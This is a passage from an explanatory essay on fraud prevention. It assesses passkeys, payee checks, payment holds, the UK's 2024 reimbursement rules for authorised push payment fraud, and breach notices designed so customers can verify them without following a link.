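The evidence for passkeys is strong, although much of it comes from security keys, small devices that use the same method. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who buy security keys are more careful than most, but the protection doesn't depend on this.

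Passkeys protect an account only if there is no easier way in. If a site still accepts a password, a fraudster can invent a fault with passkeys and ask for the password instead. Account recovery can be another way in, and making it stricter locks out more honest people who have lost their phones. In the case of the fake LastPass death certificate, passkeys would have helped only customers who no longer needed a master password.

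Passkeys confirm who is signing in, so they don't protect people from scams that ask for something other than sign-in details. The false LastPass hack led people to install a program, and the fake Coinbase agents persuaded customers to send cryptocurrency from accounts they had properly signed in to.

Software installation needs separate controls. An employer can allow only approved programs to run, which would have blocked the remote-control software in the Bitwarden fraud at most offices, but not at a company whose IT department used and had approved the same software. Home users generally choose what to install, and may mistake a warning from the operating system for part of the problem that the fake update is supposed to fix.

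### Slowing and checking payments

A payee check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. British banks introduced it in 2020, and euro-area banks have had to offer it since October 2025. It could expose a personal account posing as Nepal's relief fund. It helps much less when the fraudster's story explains the name or the warning. A caller who claims a daughter is in jail can say the account belongs to the daughter's lawyer, and a fake bank employee can tell the customer in advance that the check will fail.

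A delay can help even if the victim notices nothing wrong, and it reduces the time pressure that the invented incident creates. In the earlier example, a daughter who is safe misses half of her mother's calls. If the mother calls only once, she has an even chance of hearing the truth before she pays. If she calls five times over a few hours, the chance that her daughter misses every call is about 3%, assuming the calls are independent. A delay therefore helps most with stories that one conversation can disprove. It helps less against investment fraud, where the victim may have trusted her supposed adviser for months.

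Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In 2025, Singapore began allowing police to restrict a person's bank account for up to 30 days at a time when she is about to pay a scammer and can't be persuaded to stop. This takes away her control over her own money, so it is easier to justify as a last resort.

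Holding suspicious payments delays many honest customers because fraud is rare. In an invented example, one payment in 20,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software holds half of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones. Out of ten million payments, it would hold 250 fraudulent ones and about 50,000 honest ones, or about 200 honest payments for each fraudulent one. This imbalance is a reason to limit holds to large payments to new recipients, where a few hours' delay rarely matters. Even then, some of the people delayed will be buying a house or paying for urgent care.

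A bank can delay only the payments it makes. Sharon Brightwell's cash went to a courier, and cryptocurrency can be gone in minutes. Exchanges could offer a waiting period for transfers to new addresses, but customers would need to switch it on before a fraudster called.

### The British reimbursement rules

When a criminal uses a stolen password to make a payment, banks in many countries normally have to refund the customer because she did not authorise it. When she makes the payment herself because she believed a false story, she has traditionally had much weaker protection. Britain changed this on 7 October 2024. Victims can now get back up to £85,000, usually within five business days, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable.

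The reimbursement rules would probably cover a British mother who paid a ransom by bank transfer for a kidnapping that never happened. They don't apply to cash, card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency sent from an exchange. If she first moves the money to her own account at an exchange and sends it to the fraudster from there, she may get nothing back, because the bank transfer went to her own account.

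Splitting the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money, which might prevent later frauds. Critics worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or encourage false claims. The deduction and the negligence rule are partly a response to these concerns, though a frightened person probably isn't thinking about her refund rights.

The British payments regulator reported that firms returned more than 80% of the money lost in eligible cases during the scheme's first months. This is good evidence that the rules compensate victims, but not that they prevent fraud. A simple comparison of total losses before and after October 2024 can't show whether they do, because banks gained the power to delay payments that same month and criminals changed their methods. A better test would compare banks that had voluntarily refunded most victims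 before the rules with banks that had not.

### Notices that people can verify without a link

A fraudster can copy the wording, logo and tone of any genuine notice, so a company can't make its notices trustworthy by writing them well. It can make them easy to confirm through a route that a fraudster doesn't control. After a breach, that means:

1. sending every message from the main domain, and publishing everything there
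2. leaving out links, attachments and phone numbers, and telling customers to open the app or type the address they normally use
3. showing the same notice, with the same date, inside the customer's account
4. never asking customers to install anything, log in through a message, or move money
5. stating what the company has checked, what it doesn't yet know, and when it will next report

Equifax's response site broke the first rule. Checking for a notice inside the account would have exposed both the false LastPass hack and the fake Coinbase agents, because customers would have found either nothing or a warning. Checking the sender's address is weaker advice, since the criminals behind the death certificate fraud forged the address.

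The rule against links in company notices is worthwhile mainly because it helps customers recognize false messages later. Customers can treat any message with a link as false only if the company's genuine notices never contain one. The marketing and billing departments therefore have to follow the rule too, which is probably the hardest part.

Companies also have to reach people who have no account. They could put the notice on the front page of their main site and send letters that refer to it. People could also check a regulator's database, but this only helps if the regulator confirms each report first. The Maine attorney general's office could have caught the false VRChat notice by writing to the company at an address the office had found independently. This check might delay genuine reports by a day.

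A permanent page listing past and current incidents, with the date of the last update, would give worried customers something to find even if the company hasn't yet heard of an invented breach. The company should deny only what it has checked, because a reassurance that later events undermine, like LastPass's of September 2022, makes its next true denial less believable.

Emergency warnings can't follow all of these rules, because people may need to act before they can check. An agency should state the action to take, such as leaving a named area, in the message itself and publish the same warning on its own site. It should never combine a warning with an appeal for money, so that residents can ignore any payment code that comes with a warning.

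Studies of real breaches suggest that companies can't expect much effort from customers. In 2018 Yixin Zou and colleagues published interviews with 24 Americans about the Equifax breach. Many understood the risks, but few had taken steps to protect themselves, partly because it took effort and partly because they put it off until something went wrong. A 2020 study by Sruti Bhagavatula and colleagues used records from 249 people's home computers. Of the 63 who had accounts on sites that announced breaches, only about a third changed their passwords there.

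Neither study compared notices with and without links. Removing the link may well mean that fewer people act, and after a serious breach that could outweigh the protection against later fakes. A company can avoid much of the problem by acting itself, for example by cancelling exposed passwords and asking customers to set new ones the next time they log in normally. This protects customers even if they never read the notice.

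After its next real breach, a company could test how links in breach notices affect customers by randomly sending some a notice with a link and others one without. It could compare how many in each group secure their accounts within a week, then send both groups a harmless fake notice some months later and compare how many follow its link.
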